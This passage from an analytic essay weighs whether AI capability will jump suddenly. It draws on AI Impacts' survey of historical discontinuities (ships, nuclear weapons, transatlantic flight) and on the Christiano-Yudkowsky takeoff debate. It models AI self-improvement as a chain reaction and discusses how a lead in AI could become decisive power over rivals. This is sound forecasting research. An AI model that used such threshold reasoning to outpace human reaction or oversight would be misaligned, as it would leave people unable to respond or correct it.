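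Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate had changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and around the 1987 jump the rate increased to 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace had not checked the pattern carefully. If it holds, people who have just seen a jump should expect fast progress to continue, which leaves them less time to respond than the size of the jump alone suggests.

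### How low is the base rate?

The researchers looked for jumps, paid people to suggest them, and chose measures likely to contain them, so the 32 percent does not estimate how often an ordinary technology jumps. AI Impacts therefore described its figures as a loose upper bound. The figures could also be too low, because the researchers studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period.

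Even so, 32 percent is hard to reconcile with "extremely low". Grace wrote in 2020 that large discontinuities were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". She had earlier assumed that few existed because good examples were hard to find. Later her group received better suggestions and found jumps where it was not particularly looking for them. Yet when AI Impacts updated the review in May 2020, it kept both "extremely low base rate" and the old count of around five verified examples.

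Part of the difference comes from the length of time considered. The 32 percent is the share of trends with at least one large robust discontinuity over the whole period studied, which was sometimes thousands of years. The average rate was about 0.1 percent per trend per year, so the chance for a given trend in a given decade would be around 1 percent.

But AGI is a level of ability, and the dispute is about whether AI will reach that level by a jump. The share of all progress that comes in jumps is therefore a more useful measure. Large robust discontinuities accounted for 14 percent of progress in an average trend, and 38 percent in the trends that had at least one. These numbers come from the same hand-picked cases, so the figure for a typical technology is probably lower. Even so, "extremely low" seems to have been too strong. This matters because several of the review's other replies,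 including those on one algorithm, deployment scaling and uneven skills, rely on jumps being rare.

### The *Great Eastern* and the choice of curve

The size of a discontinuity also depends on which curve the researcher draws through the earlier data. The clearest example is the *Great Eastern*, Isambard Kingdom Brunel's iron steamship, which had about six times the volume of any other ship when it was launched in 1858. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) had no long record of the world's largest ships, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's largest sailing and steam battleships. This was a reasonable substitute, because three years before the launch the largest ship in the world was only about 4 percent bigger than the navy's largest.

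If ship size was growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of its time in tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, and 407 years ahead in weight. But the navy's ships had been growing faster and faster, and a hyperbola fits them better:

tonnage = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3)

Here c and d are constants. On this curve, one divided by the cube of the tonnage falls in a straight line over time. It reaches zero in about 1869, when the expected tonnage becomes infinite. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 years ahead of the hyperbola in tonnage and about 13 in weight.

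Those 11 years understate the jump, because the curve rises to infinity in 1869 and so no ship built in 1858, whatever its size, could have been more than 11 years early. A curve of this kind drawn through HMS *Duke of Wellington*, which set the navy's record of 3,759 tons in 1852, gives about 4,350 tons for 1858 and does not reach the *Great Eastern*'s 22,990 tons until the last month before it goes to infinity. Although the *Great Eastern* was more than five times as large as the better-fitting curve implied, it was barely a discontinuity by the survey's measure.

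Nuño Sempere, who studies forecasting, got another answer in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. He compared ships by length and counted the years until someone built one longer than the *Great Eastern*, which was not quite twice as long as earlier ships. That happened in 1899, so he put the jump at about 40 years. The same ship was thus 400, 40 or 11 years ahead, depending on the method.

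Sempere found a similar problem with records for travelling around the world. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of the trend if the record time falls by a fixed number of hours each year, and 27.5 years ahead if it falls by a fixed proportion. The first model is poor because it soon predicts negative journey times, but someone who saw only a short stretch of the data might not notice.

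The same difficulty applies to AI. If growth accelerates as Christiano expected, a forecaster who extends today's exponential trend will record repeated jumps, even though none would appear against a correctly drawn accelerating curve.

The *Great Eastern* was also a commercial failure. Brunel designed it for trade with the Far East, which never had enough traffic to fill it. Its first American voyage brought in $120,000 instead of the $700,000 the company had expected. In 1864 the owners sold it to a company that used it to lay telegraph cable. The ship was therefore a jump in size but not in value, as AI Impacts' argument about investment would predict. But Brunel and his backers invested in a ship far bigger than the market wanted, which investors following the incentives in that argument would not have done.

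### Sempere's sample of 50 technologies

Sempere pointed out that cases picked for being surprising cannot reveal a base rate. In *Added techprior database*, Sempere (2020) therefore tried again with 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, which nobody had compiled with jumps in mind. They ranged from aviation and radar to candles and condoms. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its progress had ever jumped.

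He decided that 19 of the 50 technologies had jumped, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He rated 12 of the jumps as big, which gave him a first estimate of 24 percent. He guessed that about a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' test for a large robust discontinuity. That leaves 4 in 50, or 8 percent, which he rounded to a chance of about 10 percent over a technology's lifetime.

AI Impacts had already studied eight of the technologies on the list and found large robust discontinuities in three of them. That share does not look far from the guess of one third, though eight technologies allow only a rough check. Sempere thought the robustness requirement was too strict because it excludes real jumps for which good records do not survive. He was surprised, for example, that the fall in book prices after the printing press did not qualify.

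His sample is fairer than the survey's, but his judgements are looser because they rest on one person's quick reading, often without a series of numbers to extrapolate. He acknowledged that someone interested in jumps might see too many of them. For AI, he raised his estimate to roughly 30 percent, but said he had not reached this figure in a principled way.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought 24 percent was a reasonable estimate of the chance of a big jump at some point in a field's history. He objected to using it for AGI because that jump would have to come at one particular point, around human-level ability. He also thought a jump was less likely because so much effort was already going into AI and because nobody could point to anything that would cause one. For these reasons he put the chance well below 5 percent, before allowing for the possibility that his whole approach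 was wrong.

Shah also disputed some of the cases. Sempere had counted petroleum, whose use grew rapidly after about 1850. Shah replied that the use of any new technology rises sharply when it replaces a worse one, and that nobody had been trying to maximise how much petroleum people burned. He wanted to know whether there had been a jump in something like the ability to heat a home. His test is closer to Christiano's argument, which concerns usefulness, but much harder to apply to the information in a Wikipedia article.

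### Whether ships and bridges are a guide to AI

Yudkowsky did not think the lengths of bridges had anything to do with AGI. Rob Bensinger, his colleague at MIRI, argued in 2021 that whether there is an undiscovered algorithm that can reason like a human scientist on a modest amount of computing power is a fact about computation. A world with such an algorithm, he said, need not have more sudden progress in bridges than a world without one.

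Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, answered that the survey was about how often someone finds an idea that improves something enormously when many people are spending heavily to improve it. Bridges and AI do not have to resemble each other for the survey to be informative about AI, as long as people are trying hard to improve both.

Cotra's defence helps make sense of the survey's results, but it also reveals a gap in the survey. Many of the jumps were in qualities that few people were trying to maximise, such as how high a shell flew. Grace listed as an open question whether jumps become rarer as more effort goes directly into improving a measure. Christiano's argument depends on jumps becoming rarer in this way, but the survey does not settle whether they do.

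In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a more specific objection to the comparison. He noted that people supply only the high-level ideas for a modern AI system, while an automatic training process works out most of the design. Progress therefore depends on computing power as well as human insight, and computing power has been getting exponentially cheaper. Few of the technologies in the survey relied so directly on an input with such rapidly falling costs. Ngo suggested looking instead at fields where the cost of an essential resource has also fallen exponentially, such as those that depend on DNA sequencing.

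He did not say that cheaper computing must cause jumps. If computing power can substitute for insight, its steady growth should smooth out the effects of new ideas arriving irregularly. If the two are complements, so that an insight is more useful when there is more computing power to use with it, a late discovery can have a much larger effect than an early one. Suppose an old method has reached its maximum score of 100, while a new method scores one point for every unit of computing power. If the new method is discovered when 100 units are available, the best score does not change. If it is discovered when 10,000 units are available, the best score jumps from 100 to 10,000.

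Ngo guessed that computing power and insight were substitutes when programmers wrote a lot of specialist knowledge into their systems, and were becoming complements as researchers came to rely on general methods. He was very uncertain about this, and his arguments moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. The smooth record of chess programs does not refute his guess, because it comes mostly from the earlier period.

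Fast growth also makes the survey's unit, years of progress at the previous rate, a poor one for AI, as a reader of Grace's post observed. A technology that doubles in performance every fifty years needs only a fourfold improvement to make a century of progress at once, while one that doubles every year needs a factor of about 10^30, which no invention is likely to supply. In the discussion of Sempere's estimate, another commenter considered a government that secretly spent $1 trillion on an AI system in 2020, when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. At the rate the biggest training runs had been growing, this ten-thousandfold lead would have amounted to slightly under four years of progress, too little for AI Impacts to count as even a moderate discontinuity.

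## Nuclear weapons: a new effect that arrived far above the trend

Christiano's rule allowed for exceptions, and he considered nuclear weapons the biggest. In his short post *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, he called them the "marquee example" of rapid change after a technology crosses a critical threshold.

One way to rate an explosive is by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same job as one kilogram of it. According to Grace, the best rating rose from about 0.5 to about 2 over roughly a thousand years, and then the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 in 1945. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* extends the old trend exponentially and finds that Fat Man, the Nagasaki bomb, made about 7,000 years of progress at once. The choice of curve matters little here, though it mattered a great deal for the *Great Eastern*. A straight line, or an exponential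 that leaves out early gunpowder, still gives more than 3,000 years.

Progress stayed fast afterwards. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, put the best rating in 1960 at 5 million, another thousandfold gain in fifteen years.

### What the bombs cost and what they achieved

Energy per kilogram is a technical metric. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* that energy per dollar may be a better one if the goal is cheap explosives rather than light ones. AI Impacts roughly estimated energy per dollar, using 2014 dollars.

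| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
| --- | --- |
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,400 |
| Early atomic bombs, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, including development | $111,000 |
| Weapons the United States planned in 2013 | $400 |

On these figures, the first atomic bombs were not much cheaper than conventional explosives, and the large savings came later. But the evidence is weak. The estimate for the cost of making one more bomb comes from an anecdote in which the pilot of the Nagasaki mission told an admiral just before take-off that the bomb had cost about $25 million. The prices for TNT and ammonium nitrate cover only the explosive, not the rest of the bomb, which makes conventional weapons look cheaper than they were. AI Impacts also had no long series of prices, so it could not calculate a discontinuity in cost.

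Christiano also compared weapons by the cost of killing people. He took firebombing to cost about $10,000 per death and assumed that a nuclear weapon killed about 100,000 people, so killing as many people by firebombing would cost $1 billion. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, cost about $2 billion in the money of the time. The wartime bombs were therefore roughly competitive with firebombing even with development costs included. By 1950, when the United States had more than a hundred, Christiano thought they were about ten times cheaper. That was a very fast improvement for a period in which, by his estimate, the whole economy took twenty years to double, but it came after the first bombs rather than as a jump on their arrival.

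One reader of Christiano's post objected to both measures because armies plan by targets and missions. In March 1945, nearly 300 American bombers burned much of Tokyo in one night and killed around 100,000 people. At Hiroshima, a single bomber did damage on a similar scale. Nuclear weapons were therefore a huge jump by a measure that generals cared about, the number of bombers that must reach a city to destroy it. AI Impacts' claim that investment smooths value is true in this case only if value means destruction per dollar.

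It is also unclear how much difference the first bombs made. Japan announced its surrender six days after the bombing of Nagasaki, but the Soviet Union had declared war on Japan between the two bombings, and historians still disagree about whether the bombs or the declaration mattered more. Christiano guessed that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would give a decisive strategic advantage and a two-year lead would not. The United States had a lead of just over four years, from its first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949, and it did not come to dominate the Soviet Union.

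Christiano thought that the United States probably could have done so and chose not to. In the discussion of *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, readers supported this view by quoting the mathematician John von Neumann, whom they described as a strong advocate of attacking before the Soviet Union could arm itself. Others replied that the United States had fewer than a hundred bombs as late as 1948, and that the new jet fighters could have shot down its slow bombers. One added that a four-year lead in tanks or fighter planes would also have won the Second World War, so nuclear weapons were not special in this respect.

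The delay between the first bomb and a large arsenal is the most relevant part of this exchange for AI. Enriching uranium or making plutonium took enormous factories, so countries could not quickly go from one bomb to a thousand. AI software is easy to copy, although the copies need computers to run on. A jump in AI could therefore turn into power over rivals faster than the jump of 1945 did.

### Which features AI shares

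Grace named four features of nuclear weapons that might help explain the jump. They used newly discovered physics, they received massive investment, people realised late that they were possible, and they needed a critical mass of material.

Physics explains most of the jump. In *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, Grace (2015) compared the energy in a kilogram of various materials. TNT holds 4.6 megajoules, and hydrogen, the richest chemical fuel on the list, holds 142. Tritium, the poorest nuclear source, holds about 584,000, and uranium holds about 80 million. Nothing on the list falls between hydrogen and tritium. By these figures, Fat Man released about a four-thousandth of the energy in its own weight of uranium, which was still thousands of times the energy in the same weight of TNT. Christiano agreed that this gap made the case for a jump far stronger for nuclear weapons than for any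 other technology.

Grace wrote that the change from chemical to nuclear energy "has no obvious analog in AI". Some people at MIRI suspect that it does have one. Rob Bensinger illustrated the disagreement by imagining two people in the early twentieth century arguing about how powerful a nuclear bomb might be, without understanding nuclear physics. One thinks of it as "TNT 3.0" and the other as a small sun. Bensinger called this an unfair caricature, and he did not offer it as evidence that AI capability will jump. But it explains why the two sides find each other's graphs so uninformative. If AGI will depend on new insights, as people at MIRI tend to think, then the trend in today's AI may predict AGI's capabilities as poorly as the trend in TNT predicted the power of nuclear bombs.

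*Uncontrollable Super Powerful Explosives* develops the same comparison through a dialogue set in the late nineteenth century, in which a Gradualist and a Catastrophist argue about future bombs. Ordinary explosives stand for machine learning, and the Sun stands for human intelligence, which shows that something much stronger is possible. One reader complained that the example was cherry-picked, since similar reasoning would have led people to expect personal jetpacks and routine trips to Mars. Another noted that the Sun produces very little power for its size, so nobody could have inferred from it that a sudden release of energy was possible.

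The second complaint identifies the weak point of the analogy. People in the 1890s had good reason to think that the Sun had a more powerful energy source than coal, because coal would have burned out in a few thousand years. They could not tell whether anyone would control that source, or whether weak versions would come first. Human minds likewise prove that general intelligence is possible, but someone who accepts this can still expect many useful, weaker machines before machines reach it.

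AI does have massive investment, although the money has arrived differently. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. Grace suggested two reasons for spending so much. If only powerful bombs are possible, nobody can buy a small amount of progress, so a large purchase may be sensible. The war also made speed valuable. About half the money went on enriching uranium by several methods in parallel, and Grace thought the government may have kept paying for speed until the bombs were only about as cost-effective as older weapons. If so, the rough parity in cost was partly because heavy spending offset the gains, as AI Impacts' theory predicts.

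AI developers, by contrast, have been able to buy progress in small amounts. In the 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano put spending on AI research at around $10 billion a year and expected it to grow to perhaps trillions, partly funded by AI's own revenue. Spending on that path would rise steeply, but without a sudden jump from almost nothing to the scale of the Manhattan Project.

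Late understanding is harder to judge. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, and most came to think a bomb plausible from about 1939, when it was already worth building one at enormous expense. There was no earlier period when people knew about the bomb but could make only feeble attempts to build it. People have been making feeble attempts at AGI for decades, but a particular method could still be discovered late if AI is missing some ingredient. Christiano thought this unlikely in a field as crowded as machine learning. Elsewhere in his debate with Yudkowsky, he said that small ideas rarely have big effects without a lot of further work.

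Grace showed that the critical mass could explain only a tiny part of the jump, though many people assume it was the cause. Fewer than seven years passed between the discovery of fission and the first explosion. Even if bombs had grown steadily stronger throughout that time, each year would have brought about a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

The critical mass does help to explain why no weak bombs came first. A nuclear bomb with too little material fails to sustain a chain reaction, rather than producing a small explosion. By contrast, a new technology that can eventually far outperform the old one often starts near the old one's level. Grace's example was jet-powered cars, which were only slightly faster than other cars when they first overtook them, and then kept improving.

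The writer Gwern objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible. A bomb made with poorer plutonium can "fizzle", or blow itself apart before releasing much energy, and the American Davy Crockett had the force of only about 10 tons of TNT. But its warhead weighed only about 23 kilograms, so it still released about 400 times as much energy as the same weight of TNT. A small bomb, and perhaps an inefficient one, can therefore still be far above the old trend.

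Christiano observed that making a nuclear weapon weaker or less reliable hardly makes it cheaper. AI looks quite different, because software developers can trade away speed, reliability or range of skills for lower cost, and customers may still pay for the less capable product.

### Starting high

The nuclear case also bears on the argument that AGI may be powerful from its first day, which AI Impacts called "starting high". AI Impacts gave the example of the first roller coaster. When it was built, the number of roller coasters rose from zero to one, and the most joy anyone had got from a roller coaster rose from zero to some positive amount. There was no earlier trend in roller-coaster joy from which to predict the size of that first increase.

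AGI might be especially likely to start at a high level of capability because it would be so new and its mature form would be so powerful. It might also have no useful low-quality version, just as half a word processor is useless.

AI Impacts repeated its answer about the width of the first aeroplane, that anything important should also show up in an older and broader measure. It added that if an ideal AGI would be much cleverer than a person, people are an example of a weaker general intelligence that works. People also reached their present level without immediately going far beyond it.

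AI Impacts said that a counterexample would make it take the argument more seriously, and nuclear weapons come close to being one. They started extremely high on explosive power per kilogram, which people had been improving for centuries. Having an older measure didn't prevent the jump, and only allowed researchers to record it as a discontinuity. AI Impacts' answer therefore treats "starting high" like any other jump, and whether AGI will make such a jump depends again on the base rate and on whether weaker versions are worth having.

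### The chain reaction as a model of self-improvement

Grace pointed out that Yudkowsky's nuclear analogy compared AI to a single nuclear pile, a stack of uranium and other material that does almost nothing until it is large enough and then becomes intensely active. The analogy has little to do with the history of explosives. The question is whether an AI that improves AI would behave the same way as the pile.

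The behaviour of a pile depends on its multiplication factor, k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next generation. One starting neutron leads to k neutrons, then k², then k³. If k is below 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

The total is 10 neutrons when k is 0.9 and 1,000 when k is 0.999. When k is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and above 1 each generation is larger than the last until something stops the reaction.

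For AI, suppose that each improvement made by people lets the AI contribute k further improvements of the same size, each of which leads to k more. When k is 0.5, the AI doubles the effect of human research. When k reaches 1, progress can continue without people. AI Impacts observed that feedback loops are common but rarely take over, which in these terms would mean that k usually stays below 1.

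Christiano had written that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it became great at it. Yudkowsky replied that such loops don't behave this way, because a nuclear pile with a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 produces a hugely different amount of energy from one at 1.001. The first critical pile, at the University of Chicago in 1942, had been almost critical only about an hour earlier. He thought mediocre self-improvement might likewise come a month or an hour before great self-improvement.

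Yudkowsky is right about the eventual outputs, but the difference takes many generations to appear.

| Generations after the first neutron | Total neutrons at k = 0.999 | Total neutrons at k = 1.001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 96 | 106 |
| 1,000 | 633 | 1,720 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 22 million |

A neutron generation takes a small fraction of a second, but a generation of AI research might take months. At a k of 1.001, the number of new neutrons doubles every 693 generations. With the same k and generations of a month, the pace of AI progress would take 58 years to double. An explosion within days would need much shorter generations or a k well above 1. And k may fall again as the easiest improvements run out, as it does when a fizzling bomb blows itself apart, so passing 1 does not determine how far the process will go.

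Christiano's reply was about shrinking doubling times, but it is easy to restate in terms of k. While k is rising towards 1, AI is already multiplying human progress, and people can see this happening. How long they have to react depends on how fast k rises.

| k | Multiplier on human progress | Time until k = 1, if k rises by 0.1 a year | Time until k = 1, if k rises by 0.1 a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
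| 0.5 | 2 | 5 years | 5 months |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 year | 1 month |
| 0.99 | 100 | 5 weeks | 3 days |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4 days | 7 hours |

Yudkowsky's example comes from the bottom row, where there is almost no time left. But AI with a k of 0.5 would also be mediocre at self-improvement, and it would double research speed, which would be hard to miss. The table exaggerates the warning, because the full multiplier takes time to build up. At 0.9, it takes about 22 generations to reach nine tenths of the total. If generations are slow, k could pass 1 before anyone had seen a tenfold speed-up, although progress just after that would also be slow.

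If one discovery raises k from 0.3 to 1.2, there is no warning in the model. Yudkowsky thought such thresholds exist, and cited written language and science as human inventions that made earlier gains start to compound. Christiano thought such models of AI were "bonkers" and said he would love to bet against them. The model can't be used to settle their disagreement because it takes the path of k as given.

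The Chicago pile supports Christiano more than Yudkowsky's "one hour earlier" suggests. Enrico Fermi's team had a good theory of k, the neutron multiplication factor, and instruments that tracked it. As the team added layers, it measured neutrons and plotted a quantity that would fall to zero when the pile became critical, so it could forecast roughly which layer would be the last one needed.

AI researchers had neither in 2021. When Christiano proposed measuring the speed of AI progress, Yudkowsky asked what the graph's vertical axis would even be. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls, or how quickly results improve at constant spending. Yudkowsky thought the first would be "cool to measure" but was not convinced that it mattered. Researchers have since begun to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, which is closer to k than either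 of Christiano's suggestions.

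## Crossing the Atlantic: steady trends that produced a jump

Grace noticed that four of the ten events on her list of large robust jumps were faster ways of getting something across the Atlantic: two telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight and the first intercontinental missile. Nuclear weapons jumped because they used a new source of energy, but these records jumped largely because a cable or an aeroplane that gets only halfway across the ocean is no use for crossing it. In 1865, the cable that the *Great Eastern* was laying snapped after more than a thousand miles, and messages went on travelling by ship for another year. A technology can therefore improve steadily for years without affecting the record, then break it by a wide margin once it reaches the other side.

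### The flight of 1919

Ships became faster gradually. Steamships took more than ten days to cross the Atlantic in the late 1830s and about six by the 1870s, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*. Shipping lines competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner in regular service, and by 1909 the record was about 26 knots, or 30 miles per hour.

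Aeroplanes were improving much faster.

| Year | Record speed (mph) | Longest flight (miles) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1905 | 38 | 24 |
| 1909 | 48 | 146 |
| 1912 | 108 | 628 |
| 1914 | 135 | 1,181 |
| 1919 | 191 | 1,884 |

Aeroplanes did not affect the Atlantic record until one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles between Newfoundland and Ireland. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour. Grace calculated that if it could have kept up that speed across the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. Even this overstates the aeroplane's lead, because she compared its top speed with the liners' average speed.

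In June 1919 the British airmen John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed the Atlantic in a Vickers Vimy bomber with extra petrol tanks in place of its bomb racks. The flight took just under 16 hours and averaged 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liners. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* counts the flight because a bomber that can carry two men across can also carry a weapon, and lists it as a jump of 351 years. That figure implies the liners had been gaining about 0.22 knots a year. If their speed was instead growing by a constant proportion, at the rate suggested by the fall in crossing times from ten days to six, the jump was closer to a century.

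The airspeed record, by contrast, rose steadily. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* shows an average gain of about 16 miles per hour each year, and no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate between 1903 and 1956. The same progress in aircraft therefore looks gradual when measured by airspeed, even though it produced a jump of centuries in the record for crossing the Atlantic.

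### Two smooth trends and an ocean

In a simple model of how steady trends produce a jump, liners travel at 25 knots in year 0 and gain a quarter of a knot a year. Aeroplanes also start at 25 knots but gain 6 knots a year. Their range starts at 25 miles and doubles every two years. The ocean is 1,600 miles wide.

| Year | Aeroplane range (miles) | Aeroplane speed (knots) | Liner speed (knots) | Atlantic record (knots) |
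| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 100 | 49 | 26 | 26 |
| 8 | 400 | 73 | 27 | 27 |
| 10 | 800 | 85 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| 12 | 1,600 | 97 | 28 | 97 |

In year 12 the record rises from about 28 knots to 97. At the liners' rate of improvement, the extra 69 knots would have taken 276 years, yet the speed and range of aeroplanes both grew gradually.

If aeroplanes gain *a* knots a year, liners gain *b*, both start at the same speed, and aeroplanes need *T* years to reach the necessary range, then

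size of the jump in years = T × (a − b) / b

With the numbers above, each year that aeroplanes lack the range for a crossing adds 23 years to the jump. They could cross a 200-mile strait in year 6, for a jump of 138 years, and a 25-mile strait in year 0, with no jump. Faster progress in range also shrinks the jump. If range doubled every year instead of every two, aeroplanes would cross the ocean in year 6, and the jump would again be 138 years.

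The model leaves out the trade-off designers make between speed and range. The Vimy was slower than the fastest aeroplanes of its day, partly because it had to lift so much fuel. The model also leaves out stops along the way. An American flying boat crossed in stages a few weeks before Alcock and Brown, and its longest hop covered more than half the ocean in about 15 hours. But the whole journey took more than ten days, so a liner would still have been faster.

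### The missile of 1957

In August 1957 the Soviet Union carried out the first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile, the R-7. By Grace's rough calculation, the missile cut the time to send a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. AI Impacts estimated its speed at around 10,000 knots and the jump at about 500 years of progress at the previous rate.

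In this case the threshold was partly a matter of speed itself. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts, like a thrown stone, so its launch speed determines how far it goes. If one ignores the air and the curvature of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees travels

distance = v² / g

where *v* is the launch speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. To cover 1,600 miles, the missile must leave at about 5 kilometres per second, which means that it moves over the ground at roughly 7,000 knots. No slow version could have crossed first. AI Impacts was unsure of the R-7's exact speed, but worked out that the jump would have been under a hundred years only if the missile had travelled at less than 2,314 knots. At that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres.

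Grace pointed out that physics did not make the jump inevitable. It would not have happened if aeroplanes had already reached similar speeds, or if rockets had improved so slowly that aeroplanes had time to catch up. But rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes, and a rocket had to fly far faster than the existing record to cover the distance across the Atlantic.

The R-7 was much less of an advance as a weapon. Its crew needed up to 20 hours to prepare it for launch, according to New Space Economy, a website about the space industry. A bomber ready to take off could therefore have reached New York before an unprepared R-7 left the ground.

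### Whether people could see the jumps coming

Grace thought someone watching rockets could have predicted the 1957 jump. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aeroplane speeds, and anyone could calculate how fast a rocket had to go to reach another continent. The German V-2 of 1944 already flew at about 3,000 knots, but over only about 200 miles. The US Air Force made an intercontinental missile a high priority in March 1954, more than three years before the Soviet test, so at least some influential people anticipated the jump.

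People were planning the flight years before it happened. In April 1913, when nobody had flown much more than 600 miles without landing, the *Daily Mail* offered £10,000 for the first crossing by aeroplane. An American businessman, Rodman Wanamaker, paid for a flying boat to make the attempt, and its crew planned to leave on 5 August 1914. The First World War began just before then, and the newspaper suspended the contest until the end of 1918. At the pace of the previous few years, the distance record would have passed 1,600 miles in 1915. A forecaster who extended that trend would have predicted the crossing about four years too early, but would have been right that aeroplanes would cross much faster than liners.

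Experts could still fail to foresee long-distance flight. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* recalls that only a few years earlier the astronomer Simon Newcomb had thought it all but proved that no practicable machine could carry people long distances through the air. Newcomb was reasoning from the materials and forces he knew about, and a trend in flight distances was of little use to him because he had already ruled out such a machine.

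Both forecasts depended on knowing the width of the Atlantic. Without it, an observer in 1913 could have plotted speed and range accurately but couldn't have predicted when the record would jump. Christiano's opponents can accept that the components of AI will improve smoothly, and reply that nobody knows how far they would have to improve to produce a jump in capability.

### Why investment did not prevent the jump

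AI Impacts discussed this kind of case under the heading "payoff thresholds". It replied that heavier spending in advance should keep value for money from jumping even if the technical measure jumps, and used the fast gun as an example.

That reply assumes that money can buy an early crossing, but in 1905 it could not. Engines were too weak and unreliable to lift the fuel for 1,600 miles, and even a government willing to pay a thousand times the *Daily Mail*'s prize would probably have had to wait years for better ones. Investors cannot smooth the gain by paying for an expensive version first if the obstacle takes time to overcome regardless of spending, or if nobody knows that the threshold exists.

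The war shows another weakness in the reply. The transport geographers Bowen and Rodrigue describe the war as a powerful spur to aviation that left behind thousands of surplus aircraft and unemployed pilots. Governments had paid to develop better engines and bombers, so Vickers could enter the contest by modifying a bomber it already made. When buyers in one market pay for an improvement, people in another may get it cheaply. The cost of crossing the threshold then need not be close to the value of crossing it, so value could jump too.

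Alcock and Brown's Vimy carried only the two men and about three pounds of mail, so crossing for ordinary passengers required further improvements in payload, safety and comfort. Flying boats later carried a few rich and important people. In October 1945 an airliner with 12 passengers made the first commercial crossing from North America to Europe by a landplane, an aircraft that takes off from a runway, according to Air & Space's *The Dawn of Transatlantic Flight*. Air travellers first outnumbered sea travellers in 1957, nearly four decades after Alcock and Brown's flight, according to EBSCO's *Boeing 707 Begins Commercial Service*.

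The end was sudden for the shipping companies. Jets entered service on the route in 1958 and cut the flight from 16 or 17 hours in the early post-war airliners to about seven, as The Geography of Transport Systems' *Liner Transatlantic Crossing Times, 1833* records. The liners also had their busiest year ever in 1958, with nearly 1.2 million passengers, according to The Last Ocean Liners, an online exhibition. Within a year the airlines had almost two thirds of the market, and within a decade the ships had less than 5 percent. A shipping company that looked only at its own ticket sales would have had no warning, but one that followed the airlines' figures would have had about ten years' notice, because the number of people flying had doubled between 1948 and 1952 and doubled again by 1957.

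In *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019), AI Impacts found weak support for the idea that jumps happen where people pay less attention, which favours the investment theory. The crossing record rose in small steps while liners competed for the Blue Riband, and in larger ones after aeroplanes took over and fewer people were trying to break it. But the largest jump of the period came in 1919, when an aeroplane took the overall record from the liners after decades of competition between shipping lines. That competition had made progress in ships smooth, but it could not prevent a jump when a different kind of machine took the record.

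### What could play the part of range in AI

The obvious counterpart of an aeroplane's speed is an AI's speed, since a computer can do many things far faster than a person. Reliability is a good candidate for the counterpart of range. If an AI gets each step of a job right with probability *p* and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes a job of *n* steps with probability pⁿ.

| Chance of error at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
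| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

As the error rate falls steadily, the AI goes from almost never finishing a 1,000-step job to usually finishing it. The length of the jobs it can do unaided, which researchers have since begun to measure, would grow smoothly. Someone who cared only about the 1,000-step job would see little change for a long time, and then an AI that could usually do the job, and do it very fast.

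People can make this threshold less abrupt by checking the AI's work, much as the flying boat of 1919 crossed the Atlantic by making stops. Suppose a job takes a person 40 hours. An AI does it in one hour, but someone then spends 20 hours finding and fixing its mistakes, so the job gets done almost twice as fast. If the checking falls to 5 hours, the speed-up is nearly sevenfold, and if no checking is needed, it is fortyfold. The gain arrives in stages, and customers have a reason to pay at each one. AI progress is more like the aeroplane's jump if checking takes as long as doing the work, or if a job moves too quickly for anyone to check.

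Early aeroplanes were also useful before they could cross an ocean. Louis Blériot flew the English Channel in 1909, and on 1 January 1914 a scheduled service carried a paying passenger across the bay between St Petersburg and Tampa in Florida. Armies then used aircraft that could fly only a few hundred miles. These uses support Christiano's claim that people will build and pay for weaker versions. The ocean crossing itself, however, does not support his further premise that a slightly weaker version will have almost the same effect, because an aeroplane with 95 percent of the necessary range would have come down in the sea.

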